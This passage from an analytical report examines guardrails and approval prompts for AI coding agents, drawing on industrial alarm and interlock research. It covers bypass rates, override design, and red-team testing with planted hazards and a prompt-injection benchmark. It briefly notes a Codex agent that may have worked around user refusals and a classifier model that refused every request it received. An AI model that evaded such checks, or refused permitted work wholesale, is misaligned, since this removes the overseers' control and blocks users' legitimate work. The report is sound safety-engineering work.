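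Showing people fewer prompts did not help them block more overreach, so the number of prompts may not be the whole problem. In a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight required actions itself and referred the other ten actions, including all the overreach, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group, although the difference could be chance. Going from 18 prompts to ten may also be too small a change to matter, since the decline in Anthropic's study appeared over 50 or more prompts.

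A third group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule protects people only if they refuse when prompted, and participants approved 67% of the overreach actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Participants still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

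For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

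However, 76.6% of the developers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If these answers are accurate, developers already put more effort into reviewing riskier actions, and an average over all prompts understates how well they review the important ones. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was both dangerous and unexpected, which casts doubt on the developers' accounts.

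People are also poor judges of their own reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents' work on several tasks. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A team will therefore learn little about *m* by asking its developers whether they review carefully.

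Salerno and colleagues also conclude from their interviews that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A system that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could permanently permit actions that a tired user had been approving out of habit.

### Does crying wolf change how people respond?

Researchers studied false alarms long before AI agents existed. They distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed hazards should reduce only reliance.

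Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no alarm. Others had a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or one that missed 32 of the 40 real failures.

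| Alarm | Response time after a true alarm | Sensitivity (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The students with many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse than students with no alarm at telling real failures from normal readings. This ability is called sensitivity and is measured, as in the model of the fast filter, by the distance *d* between the bell curves for harmless and hazardous cases. The students' thresholds did not differ significantly, so the false alarms had made them worse at judging, not merely more reluctant to respond.

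False alarms harmed reliance as well. Students whose alarm gave false alarms did worse on the joystick task than those with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, though the difference was clear on the gauge task but not statistically significant on the joystick task. The alarm with many false alarms also sounded 72 times and the one with many misses only eight, so some of the harm may come from interruptions.

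Other results favour accepting false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. A system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task, and the researchers considered too many misses worse than too many false alarms.

A study of real work also found no cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data from five US facilities around 497 alerts, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and they often acted before the alert sounded.

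Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the last finding suggests why there may be no effect. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so the alert only backs up a judgement they are already making. A developer who leaves an agent to work has often turned to something else and may first learn of an action from the prompt. This makes developers more like the students, who had a second task and a gauge that took effort to read.

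The share of false alarms differs even more. If one action in a thousand is hazardous, auto mode's published error rates imply about 24 spurious blocks for each miss, far above the four to one that helped the pilots. At that rate, if the agent asks about every action, 99.9% of its prompts are false alarms. Some air traffic systems come close to that. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over West Africa were false, but those alerts came about once a day, not several times a minute.

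### Alarm limits in control rooms

Plant operators have a similar problem with alarms, and their industry sets numerical limits on them. The two main references are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 version of ISA-18.2. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

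| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target of one alarm in ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, act and see the plant respond before the next alarm. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the limit given in the references for what an operator can manage over a long period is 12 new alarms an hour. These figures come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the references, not from experiments.

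Alarms can come so fast that operators miss a real hazard, as happened before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. After a lightning strike upset the plant, alarms arrived every two or three seconds for hours, and the operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

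A developer can easily exceed these rates. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained of having to click something every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes. But the limits do not apply directly to approvals, because answering a prompt takes less time than dealing with an alarm. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. Anthropic's finding that refusals fell to 5% after 50 prompts is closer to the developer's situation, although it does not establish a safe number either.

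Plants reduce alarm rates through *alarm rationalisation*. A team reviews each existing or proposed alarm against written rules, decides whether operators need it, gives it a priority and records why. The usual target is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants with tolerable alarm rates start with the few "bad actors" that sound most often.

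HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. One of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%, from ten alarms every ten minutes to just over seven. Even a substantial alarm review may therefore not be enough.

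According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, each alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response that the operator has time to carry out. Most approval prompts for routine commands would fail this test. If the right answer to a prompt is always "approve", the prompt only uses up attention. A team can remove it without losing protection by keeping such commands inside a sandbox or sending them to a classifier.

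### Decisions worth a person's attention

Whether to ask a person depends on the probability *p* that the action is hazardous, the share *q* of hazards that the person catches, the cost of a missed hazard (*C_h*) and the cost of a review (*C_r*). Ignoring the person's own spurious blocks, asking is better than simply allowing the action if:

p > C_r / (q C_h)

Suppose auto mode has allowed an action. With its published error rates and one hazard per thousand actions, the probability *p* that the action is hazardous is about 0.017%. If a review costs $1 (*C_r*) and a missed hazard costs $30,000 (*C_h*), as before, a reviewer who catches 90% of hazards prevents an average loss of about $4.60. But the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode had allowed. A reviewer with that catch rate prevents an average loss of about 26 cents, which is less than the review costs.

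If the team in the earlier example asked for approval of all 111,000 checked actions a year, it would create about 444 prompts per working day, or 55 an hour for a single reviewer. Asking only about the 1,000 irreversible actions would create about four prompts a day, and one in a hundred would concern a hazard. The reviewer would have more time for each prompt and more reason to read it.

Even then, the team could not assume that its reviewer catches 90% of hazards. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes any alarm that a site relies on to prevent a major accident as "highly managed", with extra requirements for documentation, training, maintenance and testing. If the site claims that the alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk more than tenfold, both must meet the standard for safety instrumented systems. A developer clicking through prompts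 has no such support. In the deletion example, a reviewer who misses one hazard in ten would cut expected losses from 1.7 a year to 0.17, but one who performs like the testers would cut them only to 1.6.

At the same error rates, about one in six of the actions that the guardrail blocks is hazardous, so blocked actions deserve far more attention than routine prompts. But a person may approve them out of habit. If auto mode had asked the testers to confirm its 937 blocks and they had answered as they did in the study, only 137 blocks would have stood. A warning might make people look harder, but it can also bias them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They might then uphold spurious blocks as readily as correct ones.

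A person is most useful when they have information that the guardrail lacks. With the old branches, only the developer knows whether they meant the copies on the server. The prompt should therefore name those branches, ask whether to delete them from the server, and state whether anyone can restore them. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action is reversible. Working out what a long script will do is a poorer use of the developer's time, because a system such as Caper can observe the effects directly.

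The developer should also be able to refuse a whole approach, not only a single command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether it was now complying with his refusals or had found a way around them. An option to rule out the approach would remove that doubt and save the developer from refusing each variation separately.

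Users can make some of these decisions before the work starts. If the plan for a database migration states that the last step will delete the old addresses, the user can approve or reject that step while the website is still online. The classifier can later check for that specific approval, so there is less reason to block the deletion mid-migration. The plan cannot cover steps the agent adds along the way, and an unapproved irreversible step is worth a separate prompt.

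## How spurious blocks lead people to switch the guardrail off

Users who tire of prompts and blocks can switch the checks off instead of clicking "approve" each time. Claude Code's bypass mode runs commands without asking, and Codex's Full Access mode also removes the sandbox. Suppose the guardrail blocks a developer's legitimate push. The developer changes mode to finish the job and forgets to change back. A week later the agent proposes a force-push that the guardrail might have caught, but nothing checks it.

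Ye gave this kind of bypass as a reason to limit spurious trips. There is good evidence that people disable protection that gets in their way, but much less evidence that false trips in particular lead them to do it.

### Defeated guards on factory machines

Germany's accident insurers have surveyed how often people disable the guards on industrial machines. The survey, reported in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), did not count disabled guards but collected estimates from 940 people, about two-thirds of them safety professionals. The average estimate was that 37% of guards were disabled, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. In-house safety specialists put the total at about 32%.

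The insurers' association, DGUV, lists the respondents' 1,605 reasons in an appendix. Saving time, working under time pressure and raising output made up 43%, convenience 15% and poor ergonomics 11%. The list has no category for false trips, and only 20 answers fell under "other". Some people who wanted to save time may have been losing it to false trips, but nothing in the survey suggests that this was common.

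The researchers also examined 202 cases of defeated guards. According to DGUV, disabling a guard took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases required no special tool or key. Many guards hid the work from view or slowed it down. On about 30% to 40% of the machines where people had defeated a guard for automatic operation or set-up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

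In 69% of cases, people who had disabled a guard for a particular task left it disabled when the machine returned to automatic operation, although restoring it would nearly always have been quick. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while safety inspectors and specialists rated it at 4.2. DGUV's explanation is that operators who work without a guard and come to no harm conclude that doing so is safe.

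Users of agents could easily draw the same conclusion. If one action in a thousand is hazardous, a session of 100 actions in bypass mode has a 90% chance of containing no hazardous action.

A later survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covered 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that 27% of machines had defeated guards, 10% of them permanently. The lower figure does not show an improvement on the earlier study's 37%, because that study concerned metalworking and the new estimate for wood and metal companies was 40%. The earlier study also counted guards rather than machines.

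In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as tasks for which people most often defeat guards. About 45% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers being less of a hindrance. People had also defeated guards on more machines where superiors tolerated the practice (33%, compared with 23% elsewhere). EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item about the survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

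### Bypassed interlocks at two chemical plants

In 2018, ethylene caught fire at a Kuraray plant in Texas, injuring 23 workers. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) explains that a closed manual valve had held up a transfer during a reactor startup. While looking for the problem, operators disabled an interlock that would have automatically cooled the reactor if its pressure got very high. The interlock was still off when the pressure reached that limit, so the cooling did not start. The bypass contributed to the fire, but CSB identified the main cause as relief piping that released ethylene sideways, towards workers.

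In 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia, killing two employees. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) lists bypassed safety devices among the causes. Workers had failed to fill the vessel with solvent before adding methomyl, a highly reactive insecticide. An interlock should have stopped them, but CSB found that staff had bypassed it, as they had in earlier operations with managers' knowledge. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* adds that Bayer restarted the unit too early under pressure to resume production, though that pressure doesn't necessarily explain the bypass.

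CSB does not attribute either bypass to spurious trips. Kuraray's operators were troubleshooting, and Bayer's were following an established practice. CSB also cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, which lists maintenance, troubleshooting, higher production, convenience and relief from an intermittent fault among the reasons people disable interlocks. Of these, only the intermittent fault resembles a spurious trip.

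### Assessing the incentive to defeat a guard

Designers can look for a motive to defeat a protective device before anyone acts on it. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes a method for this. DGUV's research institute developed the method and offers it as a web application, *MaSeM*. The assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its protective devices and every task people do in the protected area. For each task, they enter what someone would gain by defeating the device, such as faster output or a better view, and classify that benefit. The application then works out the incentive to defeat each device.

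*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* tested a broader version at four companies, covering 18 machines and 37 tasks. Its checklist contains 72 possible incentives. The most common were convenience (18 cases) and work that could not be done with the guard in place (17 cases). The checklist also includes poor reliability, including false alarms and trips, but the companies did not select it for any task.

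That result does not show that spurious blocks are harmless for agents. Most of the safeguards in the test were fences, covers and gates with switches, which obstruct people even when they work perfectly. A guardrail that runs in the background obstructs people mainly when it blocks something.

The tool also records bypasses better than it predicts them. It rates the probability of bypass as "high" or "significant" only if people already bypass the safeguard. Otherwise the rating is at most "moderate", however strong the incentive.

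A team could assess an action guardrail in the same way, task by task. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Task | Gain from switching the guardrail off | Incentive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running local tests in a sandbox | None | Low | None needed |
| Pushing to another company repository | Avoids repeated spurious blocks | High | Add the company's account to the trusted list |
| Running an agent overnight | Avoids waiting until morning for approval | High | Let the agent continue with other work after a block |
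| Deleting a production database | Avoids one prompt | Low, if rare | Keep the prompt |

### How often people bypass the checks on agents

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

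These figures cannot be added together because the 25% is a share of sessions, while the 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single harmless command.

Many of the allow-rules are also broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection. If they are percentages of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had removed most of it.

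Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules in OpenAI's internal traffic, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent without the usual approvals or sandbox. They also report that frustration with approvals leads users to switch to Full Access.

These bypasses are mainly a response to approval prompts rather than to a classifier's mistakes. Auto mode was not yet the default when Anthropic collected its data, and manual approval interrupts people for many harmless commands. The data therefore cannot show how many users would switch off a classifier that spuriously blocks 0.4% of harmless actions.

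Some people also bypass checks to work faster. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the company's blog. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the pace of bypass mode without its risks. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Even a person who never made a mistake could not approve actions fast enough for that. To keep such users, a guardrail has to be fast, work unattended, and make few spurious blocks.

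Both engineers also verify every tool call by hand for some work, Kunsman when an agent works on production systems and Zhou when one reviews colleagues' code. If other users do the same, the share of hazardous actions that escape a guardrail may be lower than the share of sessions in bypass mode.

### Adding bypass to the miss probability

The bypass fraction, *b*, is the share of hazardous actions that meet no guardrail because someone has switched it off or exempted them. All of these get through, as does a share *m* of the rest, so the total miss probability is:

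M = b + (1 − b)m

The next table uses auto mode's published miss rates for overeager actions and treats the 25% of sessions as *b*.

| Guardrail | *b* | *m* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, no bypass | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Both stages | 25% | 17% | 38% |
| A perfect classifier | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Fast filter alone, same bypass | 25% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Fast filter alone, more bypass | 40% | 6.6% | 44% |

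If a quarter of hazards bypass the guardrail, even a perfect classifier would do worse than the present one with no bypass. Bypass accounts for 25 of the 38 percentage points in the second row.

The fast filter alone looks better as long as people use it. But it would make about 42 spurious blocks in a day of 500 checked actions, compared with two for both stages. If that pushed *b* above about 33%, more hazards would get through in total than with both stages. The break-even point comes from setting the two totals equal:

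b + (1 − b) × 0.066 = 0.3775, so b ≈ 0.33

The stricter filter loses its advantage once new bypasses keep the guardrail from checking one in nine of the hazards it checks now. If *b* started at only 5%, the break-even point would be about 16%.

### What the model assumes

The 38% is an illustration, because it combines a bypass rate measured under manual approval with a classifier's miss rate. For the other 75% of hazards, many users were approving actions themselves. If they missed hazards as often as the testers in Anthropic's study, *M* would have been about 90%. The classifier's 17% miss rate is also uncertain, and its confidence interval gives an *M* between about 32% and 48%.

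Using 25% for *b* assumes that hazards are equally common in bypassed and guarded sessions. People may reserve bypass mode for throwaway projects, which would make *b* lower. They may also use it for long unattended runs, which contain more actions and could make *b* higher. The formula also assumes that *m* stays the same for the actions the guardrail still checks.

*M* is the probability that a hazardous action gets past the guardrail once the agent has proposed it. Training teaches the model itself to obey policy, as Trębacz and colleagues note, so the model proposes fewer hazardous actions whether or not the session is in bypass mode. This is why so few prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models even in bypass mode. Backups and restricted credentials also still work when the guardrail is off, so an *M* of 38% does not mean that 38% of hazardous actions end in a loss.

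### The best spurious-block rate when people can leave

If bypass rises with the spurious-block probability (*f*), a stricter threshold has two opposite effects. It catches more of the hazards it checks, but it checks fewer of them. The total is:

M(f) = 1 − [1 − b(f)] × [1 − m(f)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest total, provided it lies between the extremes:

b′(f) / (1 − b) = −m′(f) / (1 − m)

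Here b′(f) is how fast bypass grows as *f* increases, and −m′(f) is how fast misses fall. A slightly stricter threshold is worthwhile if it raises the share of checked hazards that the guardrail catches by a larger proportion than it lowers the share of all hazards that the guardrail checks.

For example, suppose that 5% of hazards would bypass the guardrail whatever it did, and that each percentage point of *f* adds two points of bypass. Applied to the fast filter's estimated operating curve, this gives:

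| *f* | *m* | *b* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 41% | 5.8% | 44% |
| 1% | 29% | 7% | 34% |
| 4.5% | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| 8.5% | 6.6% | 22% | 27% |
| 20% | 2% | 45% | 46% |

The best *f* is about 4.5%. A team that looked only at *m* would choose the last row, which has the worst total. If bypass grew five times as fast, the best *f* would be about 1.4% and the total about 39%.

Improving the detector helps more than changing the threshold. Under the same bypass assumption, auto mode's two stages would have a *b* of 5.8% and a total of 22%, which is lower than the filter could reach at any threshold.

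These slopes are invented. A company could estimate the real slope by randomly assigning users slightly different thresholds and comparing how many switch to bypass mode or write broad allow-rules. Comparing users who get many blocks with those who get few would be less reliable, because the two groups probably do different work.

### Managed bypass in plants

Plants cannot prohibit every bypass. Schneider Electric, which makes safety systems, notes that operators need bypasses for startup, maintenance, testing and replacing faulty instruments. Under IEC 61511, engineers are expected to plan for these bypasses in the written safety requirements.

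According to CSB's summary, CCPS advises setting criteria for disabling a safety system and requiring approval at an appropriate technical and management level. Each bypass should have a time limit and appear on a list of all currently disabled systems. A permit-to-work system, in which staff sign off each stage of a job, should ensure that someone restores the protection afterwards.

A site also needs compensating measures while a function is out of service. Schneider Electric points out that the added risk depends on how severe the hazard is and what other protective layers the plant has. If technicians disable a high-pressure trip, for instance, the site could lower the operating pressure and assign someone to watch the gauge and close the valve by hand.

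Having a procedure for bypassing interlocks is not enough, because operators may not follow it. Kuraray's operators did not use theirs when they disabled the reactor's interlocks, and the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited the company for this.

A time limit can matter more than the number of bypasses. Suppose that a share *q* of spurious blocks leads the user to switch the guardrail off, and that it stays off for the next *L* actions. If nearly all actions are harmless, the user makes about 1/(*fq*) checked actions between bypasses. If hazards are spread evenly, this gives:

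b = L / [L + 1/(fq)]

The table assumes that one spurious block in a hundred leads to a bypass.

| How long the guardrail stays off | Both stages: *b* | Both stages: *M* | Fast filter alone: *b* | Fast filter alone: *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 actions | 17% | 31% | 81% | 82% |
| 50 actions | 0.2% | 17% | 4% | 10% |

If a bypass lasts 5,000 actions, or ten days at 500 actions a day, the strict filter is nearly useless. If the guardrail comes back on after 50 actions, the strict filter misses fewer hazards than both stages do. Users might bypass the guardrail more often if they knew it would soon return, so the real gain would probably be smaller. But an automatic time limit addresses the problem DGUV found in factories, where people disabled guards for one task and left them disabled for the next.

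### Overrides for agents

Codex also has a much narrower override than Full Access. According to OpenAI, a user can type `/approve`, choose one of up to ten recent denials and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which receives the user's approval as context but can deny the action again if the policy does not allow users to overrule that kind of denial.

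| | Codex's `/approve` | Allow-rule for `python` | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | One denied action | Every command that begins with `python` | Nearly everything |
| Duration | One retry | Until someone removes the rule | Until the user changes mode |
| Further review | Yes | None while the rule applies | None |

The single-action override meets several of CCPS's conditions. It expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to restore the guardrail, and the denial is already on record. The main difference is that in a plant, someone with suitable authority approves the bypass, whereas a developer who uses `/approve` authorises their own. The second review only partly makes up for this, because the reviewer that made a mistake the first time may repeat it.

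An organisation can keep some of this authority. In Codex, a company's managed policy takes precedence over a user's own. Claude Code lets administrators set the default mode, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used this to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Engineers at Nuro use their settings to deny outright the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions.

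Anthropic's auto mode suspends broad allow-rules without changing the user's settings file, so the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. This makes auto mode easy to try, but it also means that someone who leaves it after a frustrating block gets the old exemptions back.

Users also need a way to fix the cause of repeated blocks, because a team that can loosen one rule has less reason to turn off all of them. OpenAI recommends adding folders to the sandbox if an agent regularly needs them, and writing narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. It warns that broad rules for `python` or `curl` often remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard. At Garner Health, according to Vorwerck, teams working on core intellectual property learned to adjust how permissive the classifier was for their own work.

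### When an easy override does more harm than good

An easy override could weaken protection. Factory workers defeated guards partly because it was so easy, and people given the chance to overrule a correct block may take it. If users overturn a share *v* of correct blocks, the total miss probability becomes:

M = b + (1 − b)[m + (1 − m)v]

Suppose offering an override keeps most users out of bypass mode, reducing *b* from 25% to 5%. With *m* unchanged, *M* falls only if users overturn fewer than about 21% of correct blocks. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 85% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, so an "allow anyway?" button after every block could do far more harm than good.

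Codex's override makes this less likely because the user has to open a list and select the action, although that does not guarantee careful thought. The second review also helps. If it stopped half of the hazardous retries, users could try to overturn up to 42% of correct blocks before the override became harmful. Trębacz and colleagues monitor user overrides but have not published how many there are or how many are mistaken.

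If every exception is difficult to get but bypass mode is one keystroke away, a user with one legitimate action to run would find it easier to switch off the whole guardrail than to ask for an exception. Asking for an exception should therefore take less effort than turning on bypass mode. A company can make bypass mode harder to use by requiring an administrator's approval or ending it automatically.

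For the most serious hazards, a guardrail can allow no override, as auto mode does for exfiltration and any categories an organisation adds. The classifier will still sometimes block a legitimate action, such as sending a file to a supplier it does not recognise. Anthropic lets the user proceed by either running the command personally or leaving auto mode. Running the command bypasses the classifier for only that action, while leaving auto mode removes it from everything the agent does next. The message after such a block should therefore suggest running the command by hand and not mention leaving auto mode.

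## Testing and monitoring both failure rates

A team can count spurious blocks in ordinary use, because when a guardrail blocks a legitimate push, the developer sees the denial and the system logs it. The team has to search for missed hazards, because the system logs a missed force-push as another allowed command, and nobody may notice until a colleague looks for the lost work.

At auto mode's published error rates and one hazard per thousand actions, 10,000 actions produce about 48 blocks, 40 of them spurious. Anyone who reads the blocks will find a spurious one almost at once. About 1.7 of the 9,952 allowed actions are missed hazards, so someone reading those actions at random would have to read nearly 6,000 on average to find one.

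### Proof tests in a plant

Plants have the same difficulty with a valve that is stuck open, so technicians run proof tests. A fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λτ/2, as given earlier, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the test interval.

According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, IEC 61511 requires engineers to use this kind of calculation to decide how often to test. The British regulator, HSE, checks that they have done so. Under its *Discipline guidance*, a site's safety report should give the test frequency, how the site derived it, and an example of the site's procedure for dealing with faults.

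Tests find hidden faults. *How to ensure critical element dependability?*, by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, cites a British study of the emergency valves that isolate offshore platforms from their pipelines. About 180 of these valves failed in the seven years to March 2014, and two-thirds of the failures occurred during tests. Without the tests, some of those valves might have failed for the first time in an emergency.

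A test reveals only the faults it exercises. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula that allows for this:

PFD = PC × λT / 2 + (1 − PC) × λL / 2

PC is the proof test coverage, the share of hidden faults the test can reveal. *T* is the test interval. *L* is the lifetime of the equipment, which matters because a fault the test cannot reveal may stay hidden until someone replaces the valve. With one hidden fault per million hours, yearly tests and a 20-year life, a perfect test gives a PFD of 0.0044. A test with 90% coverage gives 0.0127, almost three times as much. More than two-thirds of this PFD comes from faults the test cannot reveal, so testing twice as often would reduce it by only about 16%.

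### Planting hazards in front of a guardrail

The equivalent test for a guardrail is to submit hazardous actions deliberately and count how many it allows. Coverage matters even more here than in a plant, because a team can run a thousand exfiltration attempts without learning whether the guardrail blocks unauthorised deletions.

Testers can plant hazards without causing harm. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. The guardrail then judges a dangerous action in a realistic context, but nothing runs. *CodeIPI*, a prompt-injection test for coding agents, does run the agent's commands, but in a container that has no network connection and holds decoy secrets.

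Testers have to keep some test hazards secret from the guardrail's developers. Once developers have seen an attack succeed, they can fix that case without fixing the weakness behind it, and retesting on the same attacks will then underestimate the miss probability (*m*). This held-out set loses its value as soon as someone uses it to tune the guardrail, so testers need a supply of new cases.

A test also needs harmless actions, but the datasets that supply them have limitations too. CodeIPI's documentation reports zero false positives, but only ten of its 45 samples are harmless, so the true rate could still be as high as 26%. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is much larger, with 4,000 tool calls from real Claude Code sessions in bypass mode. Only 2,110 of them would reach a reviewer under auto mode's fixed rules, and half of those came from five users. The dataset describes the calls as benign, but its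 field for harm labels is still empty, so a team would have to check whether each block was spurious. Its documentation warns against treating the resulting block rate as the rate in real use. The dataset is better suited to comparing guardrails on identical actions.

### Retesting after a change

A team should retest a classifier when it changes the classifier's model, instructions or policy. It should also retest when it gives the agent a new model or new tools, because the agent may then propose hazardous actions that the old test did not include. The time since the last test matters less than these changes, because a classifier does not degrade with age. Apollo Research expects to start its own testing campaigns when a new version of a guardrail appears or when new agent models become more dangerous.

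Such changes can be frequent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) was checked against version 2.1.246 in late August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, 76 version numbers later in 78 days. Most releases probably don't affect the guardrail. But suppose a team releases daily, one release in 200 weakens the guardrail, and the team tests every 30 days, finding and fixing any fault. The guardrail would then be weakened about 7% of the time. A short automatic test before each release could prevent this if it covered the affected kind of hazard.

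Every retest has to measure both missed hazards and spurious blocks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced Sonnet 5, the model behind Claude Code's classifier, with the more powerful Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 hazardous actions to one. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every request that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, spurious blocks rose from 23 to 134. A team that tested only hazardous actions would have mistaken this malfunction for a large improvement.

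Results can also vary between identical runs. The same version of the classifier, run three times on the same 24 actions, missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A team that compares two versions after running each once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of its change.

### How many tests are enough

If a guardrail misses *k* of *n* independent hazards, a standard 95% confidence interval for *m*, known as the Wilson interval, is:

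(k + z²/2 ± z√[k(n − k)/n + z²/4]) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For Anthropic's nine misses in 52 cases, this gives the earlier interval of 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side of 17% would take around 220 real overeager actions, which is difficult because someone has to find each one. The spurious-block probability (*f*) is much easier to measure. About 40 blocks in 10,000 harmless calls give an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%, if the calls are independent.

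A test with no misses does not show that *m* is zero. If the true value is *m*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *m* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that *m* is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, and more if the guardrail misses any.

| Misses in the test | Tests to show *m* < 5% | Tests to show *m* < 1% | Tests to show *m* < 0.1% |
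|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | About 6,300 |

The team has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the total looks good enough, it will pass weak guardrails too often.

In the earlier example of irreversible deletions, the company needed a combined miss probability of 0.005. It would need about 600 tests without a loss to demonstrate this for the whole arrangement, but only 29 to show that one further layer fails no more than one time in ten. Testing layers separately therefore takes far fewer tests, but multiplying the results assumes that the layers fail independently, which separate tests cannot check. The company could run a smaller number of tests on the whole arrangement to look for shared causes of failure, such as credentials that can also delete the backups.

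### No successes in 720 attempts

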